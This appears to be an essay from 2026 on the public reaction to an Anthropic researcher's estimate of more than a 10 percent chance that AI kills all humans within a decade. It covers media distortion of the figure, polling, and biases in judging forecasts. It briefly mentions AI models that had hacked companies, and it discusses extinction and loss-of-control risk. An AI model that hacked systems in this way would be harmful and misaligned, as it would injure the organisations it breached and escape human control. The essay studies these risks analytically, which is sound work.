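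By Wednesday Coxon's post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so fewer people than that saw it. Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for his colleagues on AI's "extraordinary dangers". OpenAI added Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee that Wednesday, and he wrote that without better alignment he expected humanity to permanently lose control of a superintelligence.

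Hubinger's number was his personal estimate, not an official Anthropic forecast, as Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* points out. Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei, had also called for more caution about the pace of development. Many commentators still treated Hubinger's post as either a public relations disaster or marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon was harder to accuse of marketing because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still held shares in OpenAI.

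### How the claim changed in the news

Hubinger gave a lower bound of 10 percent for the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. The headlines from CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, and Fox Business, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, kept the lower bound. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped it. The difference matters because someone who thinks the chance is 40 percent can truthfully say "more than 10 percent" but not "10 percent". Some reports also credited the figure to Coxon, although it comes from Hubinger's reply.

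Other outlets left out the number. An Axios explainer referred to a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade, which would also be true if the chance were one in a billion. Novara Media's headline, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, and City AM's, *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, give no probability.

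The date also changed. The first Axios story opened with a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That fits Coxon's post, but Hubinger's ten-year period ends in 2036. A reader who combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date gets a forecast that neither man made. It is also more frightening, because moving the deadline to the end of 2030 raises the yearly risk from about 1 percent to about 2.4 percent.

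Writers compared the risk to very different things. The subheading of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* put the figure slightly below the New York Jets' chances of reaching the football playoffs, which makes extinction sound unlikely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing didn't know how to make it safe. The computer scientist Cal Newport went further and titled his essay as if Anthropic had threatened to kill billions of people.

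The number may not have been what alarmed people. People around the world shared the passages of Coxon's post that news reports quoted, and those passages contain no percentage.

### Polls before and after the warnings

The polling company Public First questioned Americans online for Politico from September 13 to 15, less than a week after the posts. According to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report on the poll by the Russian state agency Sputnik, 78 percent saw some risk that AI would destroy humanity: 17 percent thought it almost certain, 46 percent called the risk large or moderate, and 15 percent called it small. Only 7 percent saw no risk. The figure in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) matches the sum of the top answers, but respondents had rated a risk and may not have felt any fear. Those answers add up to about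 70 percent in Anadolu Agency's *Anket*, which covers the same poll, so the total is uncertain by several points.

A person who agreed exactly with Hubinger could have called the risk small, moderate or large, because a one-in-ten chance is small for most events but large when the event is everyone dying. The 17 percent who chose "almost certain" went far beyond anything he had written.

At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a poll on whether future AI could threaten human survival. We can't tell whether the warnings had changed anyone's mind, because the closest earlier polls worded their questions differently. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and Android Central reported a 2025 poll on whether AI was likely to destroy humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end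 humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken a few months before Coxon resigned.

| Date of poll | What people agreed with | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
| 2025 | AI somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% | Android Central |
| May–June 2026 | Humanity likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |
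| September 13–15, 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | Sputnik |
| September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University |

Differences in wording probably account for much of the table's rise from 27 percent in June to 63 or 73 percent in September, and much of its fall from 53 to 27 percent between 2025 and June 2026. The fall would otherwise mean that half of the people who expected AI to destroy humanity changed their minds during a year of rapid progress, which is hard to believe. "Could threaten" is easier to agree with than "likely to go extinct", and people can be very concerned about something they think unlikely.

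Quinnipiac University asked one question both before and after the warnings. In March, 55 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). After the warnings, the share was 53 percent. The episode therefore seems to have had little effect on people's general opinion of AI, which had already worsened. People may still have become more worried about extinction, since that has little to do with whether AI is useful at work.

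YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares responses to similar questions over a longer period. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. The share has since risen to 61 percent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44 percent. Both groups could hear the same expert estimates, so the size of those estimates alone would not explain the split. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap in a poll from September 18 to 21, in which 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In August 2023, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), Democrats and Republicans had been almost equally likely to think AI could someday threaten the human race, at 75 and 78 percent.

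The June poll suggests that in September voters' attention to the danger of AI changed more than their belief in it. Only 6 percent of voters in the poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25 percent thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. More than nine in ten of the people who expected AI to end humanity cared more about something else. They already believed the danger was real, but Hubinger and Coxon may have given them a reason to think about it.

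Few people concluded that AI development should simply end. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow it rather than stop it. In a Quinnipiac University poll that offered four options, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the Politico poll, 48 percent favored a pause and 31 percent wanted to continue.

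### What probability people give themselves

Polls that offer answers such as "somewhat likely" don't measure what probability people have in mind. In a YouGov survey on threats to humanity, 44 percent of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 70 percent thought so of nuclear weapons, and 62 percent of an act of God. At least 32 percent must have thought so of both nuclear weapons and an act of God. They can hardly have believed that each was more likely than not to wipe out humanity, since only one of them could. For many people, "somewhat likely" apparently means little more than "possible".

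In 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans to estimate the risk of extinction from AI as a percentage. The median estimate was near 15 percent, but the most common answers were near 1 percent, because many people thought the risk almost negligible while the rest gave a wide range of much higher numbers. Among college graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median was only 2 percent, so the public's estimate depends on the sample and on how researchers ask the question.

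These figures make the reaction to Hubinger more puzzling. About half of the people in the Rethink Priorities survey had given a higher number than his minimum. If they really believed it, hearing an expert put the risk somewhere above 10 percent should have left them unmoved or even slightly reassured. For someone near 1 percent, Hubinger's figure was at least ten times as high, so he could have alarmed them by changing their estimate. He could have alarmed people who already had higher estimates only by making them take those estimates seriously.

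There is some evidence on how quickly such estimates move. In Kestin and Soares' March 2026 Harvard survey, the audience's median estimate rose by 20 points during a single talk. But that median was already ten times that of AI researchers before Soares began, and people who consider the subject science fiction probably didn't attend. The survey had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt pressure to agree with him. Respondents were also told to assume that companies would go ahead largely unimpeded, which should have produced higher estimates than a question that allowed for governments stepping in.

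The Harvard result shows that a persuasive speaker can raise the estimates of people who are already worried. It is weak evidence about people who hear "10 percent" in the news, and it doesn't show whether the number alone persuades, because Soares gave his audience a book's worth of arguments.

### Probability neglect

When an outcome provokes strong feelings, people seem to respond to how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. Psychologists think this may explain why a modest probability can cause so much alarm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this tendency "probability neglect" in a 2002 article.

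In the best-known study, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock.

| Median price to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The amount students would pay to avoid losing money rose steeply with the chance of the loss, as it should, but the amount they would pay to avoid an electric shock hardly rose with the chance of the shock. They would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. In another experiment, students chose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. When either prize was certain, 70 percent chose the money, but when each had a 1 percent chance, 65 percent chose the kiss.

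In a small experiment, Sunstein asked law students the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the cancer was described plainly, the median offer was $25 for a risk of one in a million and $100 for a risk of one in 100,000. When it was described gruesomely, the median was $100 for both risks. Average offers were higher for the larger risk under both descriptions, but far less than ten times higher, although the risk was ten times as large.

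The evidence is weaker than it appears from these numbers. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments with thousands of people in many countries, failed to reproduce the result about the kiss. The project didn't repeat the shock experiment, which used hypothetical prices.

If extinction works like the shock, people should be almost as frightened by a 1 percent chance as by a 10 percent one, provided they can picture it. Probability neglect could then explain both the quiet years and the panic. Hinton's figure came with no image that most people could connect to their own lives, so it aroused little feeling. Coxon's post described "superhuman systems that can hack anything", and it came after a summer in which AI models had hacked companies. On this account, people ignored the earlier forecasts and panicked at the later one because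 they were responding to how vividly they could imagine the disaster and hardly at all to its probability.

But someone who took probabilities seriously could have reacted the same way. Sunstein was concerned about excessive fear of tiny risks, and a 10 percent chance of extinction is not tiny. A careful person might support precautions that require little sacrifice about equally at 1 percent and at 10 percent, since both are far above the probability at which such precautions become worthwhile. The September polls didn't vary the probability. To detect probability neglect, researchers would have to tell some people the risk is 1 percent and others that it is 10 or 30 percent, then see whether support changes for a demanding precaution, such as a long halt to AI development.

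### Why this warning and not earlier ones

The speaker, the figure, the missing plan and the news about hacking all reached the public within a few weeks, so this episode alone can't show which contributed most to the alarm. It does show that people don't always dismiss a warning because its stated probability is low. Comparing it with earlier warnings that attracted less attention also helps rule out some simple explanations.

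The size of Hubinger's figure can't fully explain the alarm. Nolan notes that AI researchers' median answers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey were already 5 and 10 percent, depending on the question. Elon Musk had gone as high as 20 percent, and Amodei had told Axios there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Hubinger's figure was no higher, but it was more concrete. It was for the death of all humans within ten years, whereas the survey questions had no deadline and Amodei's outcome could mean many things.

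Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had also warned from inside a company without causing the same alarm. When a chief executive says his product is dangerous, people can suspect him of advertising how powerful it is. Coxon, however, had given up money to leave, and he claimed that executives soften their language in public and admit their fear in private. Hubinger, who still worked at the company Coxon had left, then confirmed the main point. Newport found the colleagues' replies more shocking than the resignation, which was one of several at AI companies in recent years. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74 percent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so an employee who seemed to be admitting what his bosses wouldn't may have been more convincing than they were.

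Hubinger's admission about alignment may have mattered as much as his estimate. The summary of Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, mentions that Anthropic has no plan yet but omits the 10 percent. Someone who hears only a probability can assume that experts have the problem under control, as people mostly do with nuclear power stations. Marks wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". After that, a listener had less reason to see 10 percent as the small risk that remains once the safety work is done.

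The comparison with aircraft made the figure easier to judge, because people expect planes to be much safer than that. It also exaggerates the risk somewhat if the listener imagines a 10 percent chance of dying on each flight, since Hubinger's figure covers a decade. Someone who flew once a week for ten years and had a 10 percent chance of dying over that period would face a risk of about 1 in 4,900 per flight. Fatal airliner accidents happen about once in several million flights, so an airline that dangerous would still be grounded at once.

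Planes also differ from AI in that passengers choose to board them. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits, and concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they take them voluntarily. Paul Slovic and other psychologists later argued that voluntariness matters less than things that often go with a lack of choice, such as dread and the possibility of many deaths at once. The risk of extinction from AI is involuntary and has both of these features. Coxon also points out, with the phrase "gambling with our lives", that some people are choosing the risk for everyone else, which gives listeners a reason to be angry as well as afraid.

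Anger at a decision is also easier to act on than fear of a natural disaster. Coxon addressed his appeal to other AI researchers, but Fortune (2026) reported that people on social media were soon urging one another to call their legislators. People who had ignored Hinton's 10 percent because they could do nothing about it now had a way to act, even though a single call has almost no effect on the chance of extinction.

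## How a forecast is judged once the outcome is known

Hubinger's ten-year period ends in September 2036. If humanity is still here then, that will be only slight evidence against his forecast of "more than 10 percent". Many people will still say that he was wrong and that those who gave a much lower number were right, which would be justified if he had said 95 percent.

### What a fair judge would conclude

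Forecasters usually grade a probability with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

score = (*o* − *p*)²

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time.

| Forecast | Score if nothing happens | Score if the event happens |
|---|---|---|
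| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

If a catastrophe never comes, a 10 percent forecast of it gets a nearly perfect score. Lower forecasts score better still, and zero scores best, but a forecaster who says zero gets the worst possible score if the catastrophe happens. Suppose she believes the chance is 10 percent. If she says so, her expected score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.09, where lower is better. If she says 0 or 20 percent instead, it is 0.10. She can't expect to do better by reporting a higher or lower number than she believes, so the score rewards honesty, provided that someone records it whether or not the catastrophe happens.

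Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe in the next decade and another gives 1 percent. A catastrophe would strongly favor the higher forecast, but a decade without one would favor the lower forecast by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. A listener who trusts both forecasters equally would start at 5.5 percent, halfway between them. If no catastrophe occurs and both repeat their forecasts for the next decade, her estimate should fall to about 5.3 percent.

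A year without catastrophe should barely change a listener's view of which forecaster is right. If one forecaster puts the risk over a decade at 10 percent and another puts it at 1 percent, and the risk is the same every year, then the first gives a year without catastrophe a probability of about 99 percent and the second gives it 99.9 percent. A listener who thought both equally likely to be right should, after such a year, favor the second by about 50.2 to 49.8.

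For AI, even this may overstate how much evidence a quiet year provides, since Hubinger is mainly worried about future models. If he expected almost all of the risk to come after 2031, five quiet years before then would be just what he predicted, and his estimate for the rest of the decade should not change. A forecaster who thought the risk was constant should lower her estimate from 10 percent by 2036 to about 5 percent once half the period has passed, even though she has not changed her mind about anything. People who don't know why the figure fell could easily take it as an admission that she had exaggerated.

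### Judging a decision by how it turned out

It is often reasonable to think less of a decision that ended badly, because outsiders rarely know what the decision makers knew. After a space-shuttle accident, for example, a reasonable first guess is that someone made a poor decision. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people still judge a decision by its outcome when they know everything the decision maker knew, including the odds. In that case the outcome reflects only luck beyond what they already know, and letting it affect their judgment of the decision is outcome bias.

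In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read about a series of medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

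Every student rated both versions, some distance apart in a list of 15 cases, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. This probably made the effect look smaller than it is. The researchers asked the last eight students whether the outcome should matter, and seven said no. Four of the eight also said they had ignored the outcome, but it had affected the ratings of all four.

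In medical cases, people may suspect that the doctor knew more than the story mentions. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with simple gambles, and told people to imagine that a fair roulette wheel settled the result. When a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300, people rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30. The average was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he took the certain $200. His choice then averaged 15.1 if people learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

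One reason may be that an outcome draws attention to the arguments that pointed toward it. A death on the operating table makes the 8 percent risk look like the main consideration, and a recovery does the same for the five extra years. In a second experiment, Baron and Hershey asked people to rate the importance of various considerations. They found this pattern when a doctor made the choice but not when the patient did, and concluded that attention couldn't explain the whole effect.

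A much larger replication found the same bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Participants had to state the 8 percent risk correctly before rating the decision. They rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average when the patient lived and 0.45 when he died. When the patient himself had decided, the average ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. Neither study included a group who rated the decision without learning the outcome, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from good outcomes raising the ratings and how much from bad outcomes lowering them.

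Most of the original students who were asked thought that outcomes shouldn't count, but only 44 people in the replication said so, which affects whether "bias" is the right word. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a death (0.96). Perhaps the others believe that a decision is only as good as its result. Some may also have misread the question, which asked whether they should take "the outcome" into account, as being about the operation's possible outcomes.

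An operation with an 8 percent chance of death succeeds 92 times in 100, and each time people rate the doctor higher than they would have if the patient had died. Many researchers' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are close to 8 percent. Governments and companies that press ahead with AI despite a 10 percent chance of catastrophe will probably look wise afterward for the same reason, whether or not the benefits were worth the risk.

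### Misremembering how likely it seemed

Participants in the surgery experiments could read the 8 percent figure in the text. People looking back on real events mostly have to reconstruct how likely those events seemed beforehand, and knowing the outcome can change the reconstruction. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff first demonstrated it in a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

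Fischhoff gave Israeli students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes for each. He didn't tell one group how the event ended. He told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened, which was false for three of them. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome from the information in the account. Those who hadn't been told the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34 percent, compared with 57 percent among those who had been told the British won. Telling students that an outcome had happened raised their estimate of its probability for all 24 outcomes tested, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

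The effect also appeared with outcomes that had seemed improbable. Students who didn't know how a psychotherapy case had ended gave one ending an average probability of 6.3 percent, while those who read that it had occurred gave it 12.3 percent. The proportional increase tended to be larger for less likely outcomes. Students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts seemed important. The account of the war mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", and students who thought the British had won rated this detail as much more relevant than those who thought they had lost.

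Telling people to disregard the result barely helped. In a second experiment, students who read an outcome had to answer as if they hadn't known it, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third, students guessed the answers of other students who hadn't known the outcome, and they were off by 8.7 points.

Some of this could be sensible learning. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of someone who draws balls from an urn, replacing each one, without knowing the mix of red and blue. After she has drawn two of each, the chance that the next ball is blue is 50 percent. If it does turn out blue, she has reason to think that the urn contains more blue balls than she had assumed. If every mix seemed equally plausible at the start, her estimate for the draw after that should be 4/7, or about 57 percent. But she would be wrong to say that she had thought it was 57 percent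 all along, or that other people should have.

People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Richard Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Weeks or months later, they tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed hadn't. According to a summary by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, 84 percent of them showed this bias. It was stronger after three to six months than after two weeks, and weaker for events that hadn't happened.

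The weaker half of that result applies after a decade without a catastrophe. A person who thought in 2026 that AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone may in 2036 remember her estimate as 5 percent. Hubinger's written figure won't have changed, so it will look more extreme to her than it did at the time.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online replication catalogue, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference in the main comparisons, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled everything. The other failure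 is a 2024 study by Pinto, who also looked at symptoms of depression and described the result in nearly the same words, so the two failures may not be independent.

These tests used brief accounts of events that meant nothing to the participants, and the study of Nixon's trips used a different method. Hindsight bias is probably real, but the 10.8 points are not a reliable measure of how far people would misjudge a forecast about AI. The evidence for outcome bias is stronger. Outcome bias doesn't depend on misremembering the odds, so the two biases can add up. After a disaster, people may think the danger was more obvious than it was, and also blame the decision makers more than even that mistaken belief would justify.

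### When the "unlikely" event happens

People also judge the forecaster. In the three experiments by Jenkins and colleagues, an expert gave an event a low probability and the event then happened. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and how much they trusted the expert to give complete and unbiased information, both before and after they learned the outcome. The expert's credibility was the average of the knowledge and trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

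In the first experiment, 291 people read about an erupting volcano. A volcanologist gave the chance that the lava would reach 3.5 kilometers in one of four ways: "unlikely", "20% likelihood", "unlikely (20% likelihood)" or "20% likelihood (unlikely)". Before participants learned the outcome, the wording made no reliable difference to the volcanologist's credibility. After they learned that the lava had gone beyond 3.5 kilometers, the volcanologist lost credibility whatever the wording, but the loss was smallest with the number alone and largest with the word alone. The loss was also significantly larger when the word came before the number than when the number was given alone.

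The wording accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in people's ratings of how correct the forecast had been, compared with 8 percent of the variation in lost credibility. Both results replicated in a second sample of 300 people.

The other two experiments concerned a forest fire or a flood, and tested whether a range works as well as a single number.

| Experiment | People | Wordings compared | Loss of credibility |
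|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 291 | "unlikely", 20%, and both in either order | Most with "unlikely", least with 20% |
| Fire or flood | 243 | "unlikely", 20%, 10–30% | Most with "unlikely"; no difference between the others |
| Fire or flood | 246 | 20%, 10–30%, 15–25% | No significant difference |

If a catastrophe happened, Hinton's "10 to 20 percent" should therefore lose him no more credibility among survivors than a single figure would. In the third experiment, the expert lost more credibility with participants who were worse with numbers. Even those participants were fairly good with numbers by ordinary standards, though, and the researchers want to see the result repeated in a more varied sample.

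It is fair for the volcanologist to lose some credibility when the lava arrives after a 20 percent forecast. Suppose someone is unsure whether the volcanologist has real skill or might as well have said 50 percent. The lava's arrival was two and a half times as probable under a 50 percent forecast as under a 20 percent one, so it is some evidence against the volcanologist. But if "unlikely" and "20%" meant the same thing, a fair judge would reduce the volcanologist's credibility by the same amount for either. Jenkins and colleagues chose 20 percent because earlier research had found that people translate "unlikely" as roughly that number, so the wording shouldn't have made much difference.

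Jenkins and colleagues think the reason is directionality. "Unlikely" led people to expect the lava to stop short, so its arrival contradicted that expectation, while "20%" pointed less clearly either way. An earlier study by Jenkins, Harris and Lark fits this explanation. Forecasters who used numbers again kept more credibility when the forecast chance was low, but not when a "likely" event failed to happen. "Likely" and a high percentage both suggest that the event will happen, so a forecaster's credibility suffers equally with either when it doesn't.

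Jenkins and Harris tested this more directly and found weaker support. They had 436 people read forecasts whose wording either matched what happened later or clashed with it. When the stated chance was high, experts lost more credibility if their wording clashed with the outcome. When it was low, experts who said "doubtful" lost no more credibility than those who said "small chance", although people rated their forecasts as less correct. Since "small chance" may itself be ambiguous in direction, the comparison might have been too weak to detect an effect.

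People trusted the expert less after the event but were more willing to act on the next 20 percent forecast. In the volcano experiment, people read after the eruption that two years had passed and that the same expert had made the same forecast again. They were now somewhat more inclined to evacuate the city at once, and the wording made no significant difference. In the fire and flood experiments, people were willing to pay more than before to insure their belongings, again regardless of the wording. However, choosing to evacuate in a questionnaire involves none of the disruption of a real evacuation, and many people explained their choice with some version of "better safe than sorry".

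### When it doesn't happen

Events forecast at 20 percent should happen one time in five, and Jenkins and colleagues studied only cases where the event happened. Their advice to use numbers for "unlikely" events wherever possible therefore rests on a minority of cases. Collins and Mandel also tested cases where the event did not happen.

Collins and Mandel had 258 Americans and Canadians imagine asking a financial adviser about a company's stock. The adviser told some participants either that the stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially over the next year or that it had "about a 20% chance" of doing so. For others, the forecast was "likely" or "about a 70% chance". Everyone then read that they had acted on the forecast, buying the stock if the forecast was high and not buying if it was low, and learned how the stock had performed. They rated how accurate the forecast was, how much credit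 or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future. The researchers combined these answers into a single measure of credibility.

Unlike Jenkins and colleagues, they did not ask people to rate the expert before learning the outcome. They argued that someone who has read one sentence from an expert has little basis for rating her, and that asking might draw attention to credibility and change the later answers.

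When the stock rose after a low forecast, people judged the adviser who had said "20%" more favorably than the one who had said "unlikely", as in the volcano experiment. They favored the adviser who had said "unlikely" when the stock didn't rise. For high forecasts, the wording made no difference, whether or not the stock rose. A second experiment, with 601 people and numerical forecasts of 25 and 75 percent, produced the same pattern.

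| Result after a low forecast | More credible wording | Advantage, first experiment | Advantage, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock rose | The number | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Stock didn't rise | "Unlikely" | 0.80 | 0.46 |

The advantages are in standard deviations and range from medium to large by the usual conventions of psychology. A general preference for hearing numbers can't explain them, because the number would then have had the advantage in both rows.

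Another possibility was that people took "unlikely" to mean a much lower chance than 25 percent. The word would then have been the more accurate forecast when the stock stayed down and the less accurate one when it rose. In the second experiment, participants translated the word into a number, and their average was 48 percent, so this explanation fails as well. (It is a strangely high average, and higher than in most other studies.)

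Collins and Mandel think people mostly judge a forecast by the advice they read into it. "Unlikely" sounded like a recommendation not to buy the stock, which was good advice when the price stayed down. "About a 25% chance" sounded less like a recommendation, so people gave it less credit or blame for how things turned out. In the second experiment, credibility had a correlation of 0.60 with whether a clear recommendation had worked out. After allowing for that, credibility had no detectable relationship with the distance between the stated probability and the outcome.

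That last result is weaker than it looks for the numerical forecasts. They were all either 25 or 75 percent, so every forecast on the right side of 50 percent missed by the same amount, as did every forecast on the wrong side. To test whether people give any credit for precision, researchers would have to vary the numbers more, for example by comparing advisers who said 10 and 40 percent about the same stock.

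No one seems to have run the experiment with a disaster. The event in both experiments was a gain, and participants followed the forecast by doing nothing. If the results carry over to AI, a researcher who calls a catastrophe "unlikely" will get more credit after a decade without one than a researcher who says "10 percent", even if they meant the same thing. Collins and Mandel suspect the pattern would be stronger when lives are at stake. But the reaction could also depend on how people acted on the forecast. Someone who paid for an expensive precaution because of the 10 percent forecast might resent the forecaster more than an investor resents an adviser for a stock she never bought, while someone who ignored the forecast may not remember it.

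If the pattern does carry over, a forecaster who cares only about her reputation has a reason to use the vaguer wording. At a true chance of 10 percent, the catastrophe does not happen nine times in ten, and each time she looks better for having said "unlikely." Given the advantages in the second experiment, "unlikely" is the better choice for her whenever the chance is below about 37 percent, and given those in the first, the limit is about 45 percent. The whole moderate range is below both limits. Her listeners' interests are different, since "unlikely" leaves them guessing what she meant.

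### Forecasts that only survivors can check

A forecaster who gives extinction a one in ten chance can't be credited in the one case where it happens. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to point out that Hinton warned of it. Anyone who can check his forecast against the outcome will therefore find that extinction didn't happen.

Suppose that on each of a hundred planets like Earth, one forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of extinction from AI within a decade and another gives zero. If 10 percent is correct, everyone dies on about ten of the planets. On the other ninety, people conclude, wrongly, that the second forecaster was right and the first had worried about nothing. No one ever concludes the reverse, because no one survives on the planets where the catastrophe happened.

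The Brier score normally rewards honest forecasts, but it fails to do so for human extinction. A forecaster who gives an ordinary event zero probability risks scoring 1, the worst possible score, if it happens. After extinction, no one would be left to record that 1. The only score anyone can give is therefore *p*², which is best when *p* is zero, however dangerous the technology is. Huang's forecast of zero risk that AI ends the world by 2030 can only ever receive a perfect score, at least if "ends the world" means that everyone dies.

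Philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence that the risk of catastrophe was low. One view is that it is no evidence, because nobody could have observed anything else. The opposite view is that it counts in the usual way, because survival was more probable if the risk was 1 percent than if it was 10 percent. For forecasts in the moderate range, the disagreement matters little. Even on the second view, a quiet decade favors the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.1, which is far too little to show that the higher forecast was wrong.

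Fischhoff raised a similar difficulty about nuclear war, asking who could prove someone wrong for claiming that the chance of one during the 1960s was zero, 7 percent or 98.6 percent. The decade passed without one, which refuted only an estimate of 100 percent. He was writing about events that happen only once and did not need to consider who would be left to judge. His examples also show that a decade without nuclear war is much stronger evidence against an extreme forecast like 98.6 percent than against a moderate one like 7 percent. It favors 7 percent over 98.6 percent by a factor of about 66, but favors zero over 7 percent by a factor of less than 1.1.

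People can check a forecast of a catastrophe short of extinction whether or not the catastrophe happens. If AI killed a tenth of humanity, roughly the threshold used by the forecasting tournament and the 2026 expert panel, the surviving nine-tenths could compare the forecasts with the event. But an estimate without a deadline, such as Bengio's 20 percent chance that AI "turns out catastrophic," can never be proved wrong, because its defenders can always say that the catastrophe hasn't happened yet.

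## What warnings without a disaster do to trust and to the willingness to warn

A forecaster who correctly gives ten separate dangers a 10 percent chance each should expect about nine of them not to happen. Each one that doesn't happen is only slight evidence against her, but few listeners judge her that way, and people may stop listening after several. Weather services have faced this problem for decades, and they issue enough warnings for researchers to study how people respond when the danger doesn't occur.

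### Tornado warnings

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Forecasters worry about a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore the next warning after several false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested whether tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. With other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent. Longer notice of a tornado prevented about as many casualties as fewer false alarms did, so forecasters couldn't expect to save lives by detecting more tornadoes if that also meant more false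 alarms.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people what they did when they heard a warning, which casualty figures don't show. They asked within a month of severe storms in each person's area. In counties where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, people were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. Each extra percentage point lowered the odds that someone took protective action by about 2 percent, so the odds in a county where 90 percent of warnings were false would be less than half those in a county where 50 percent were.

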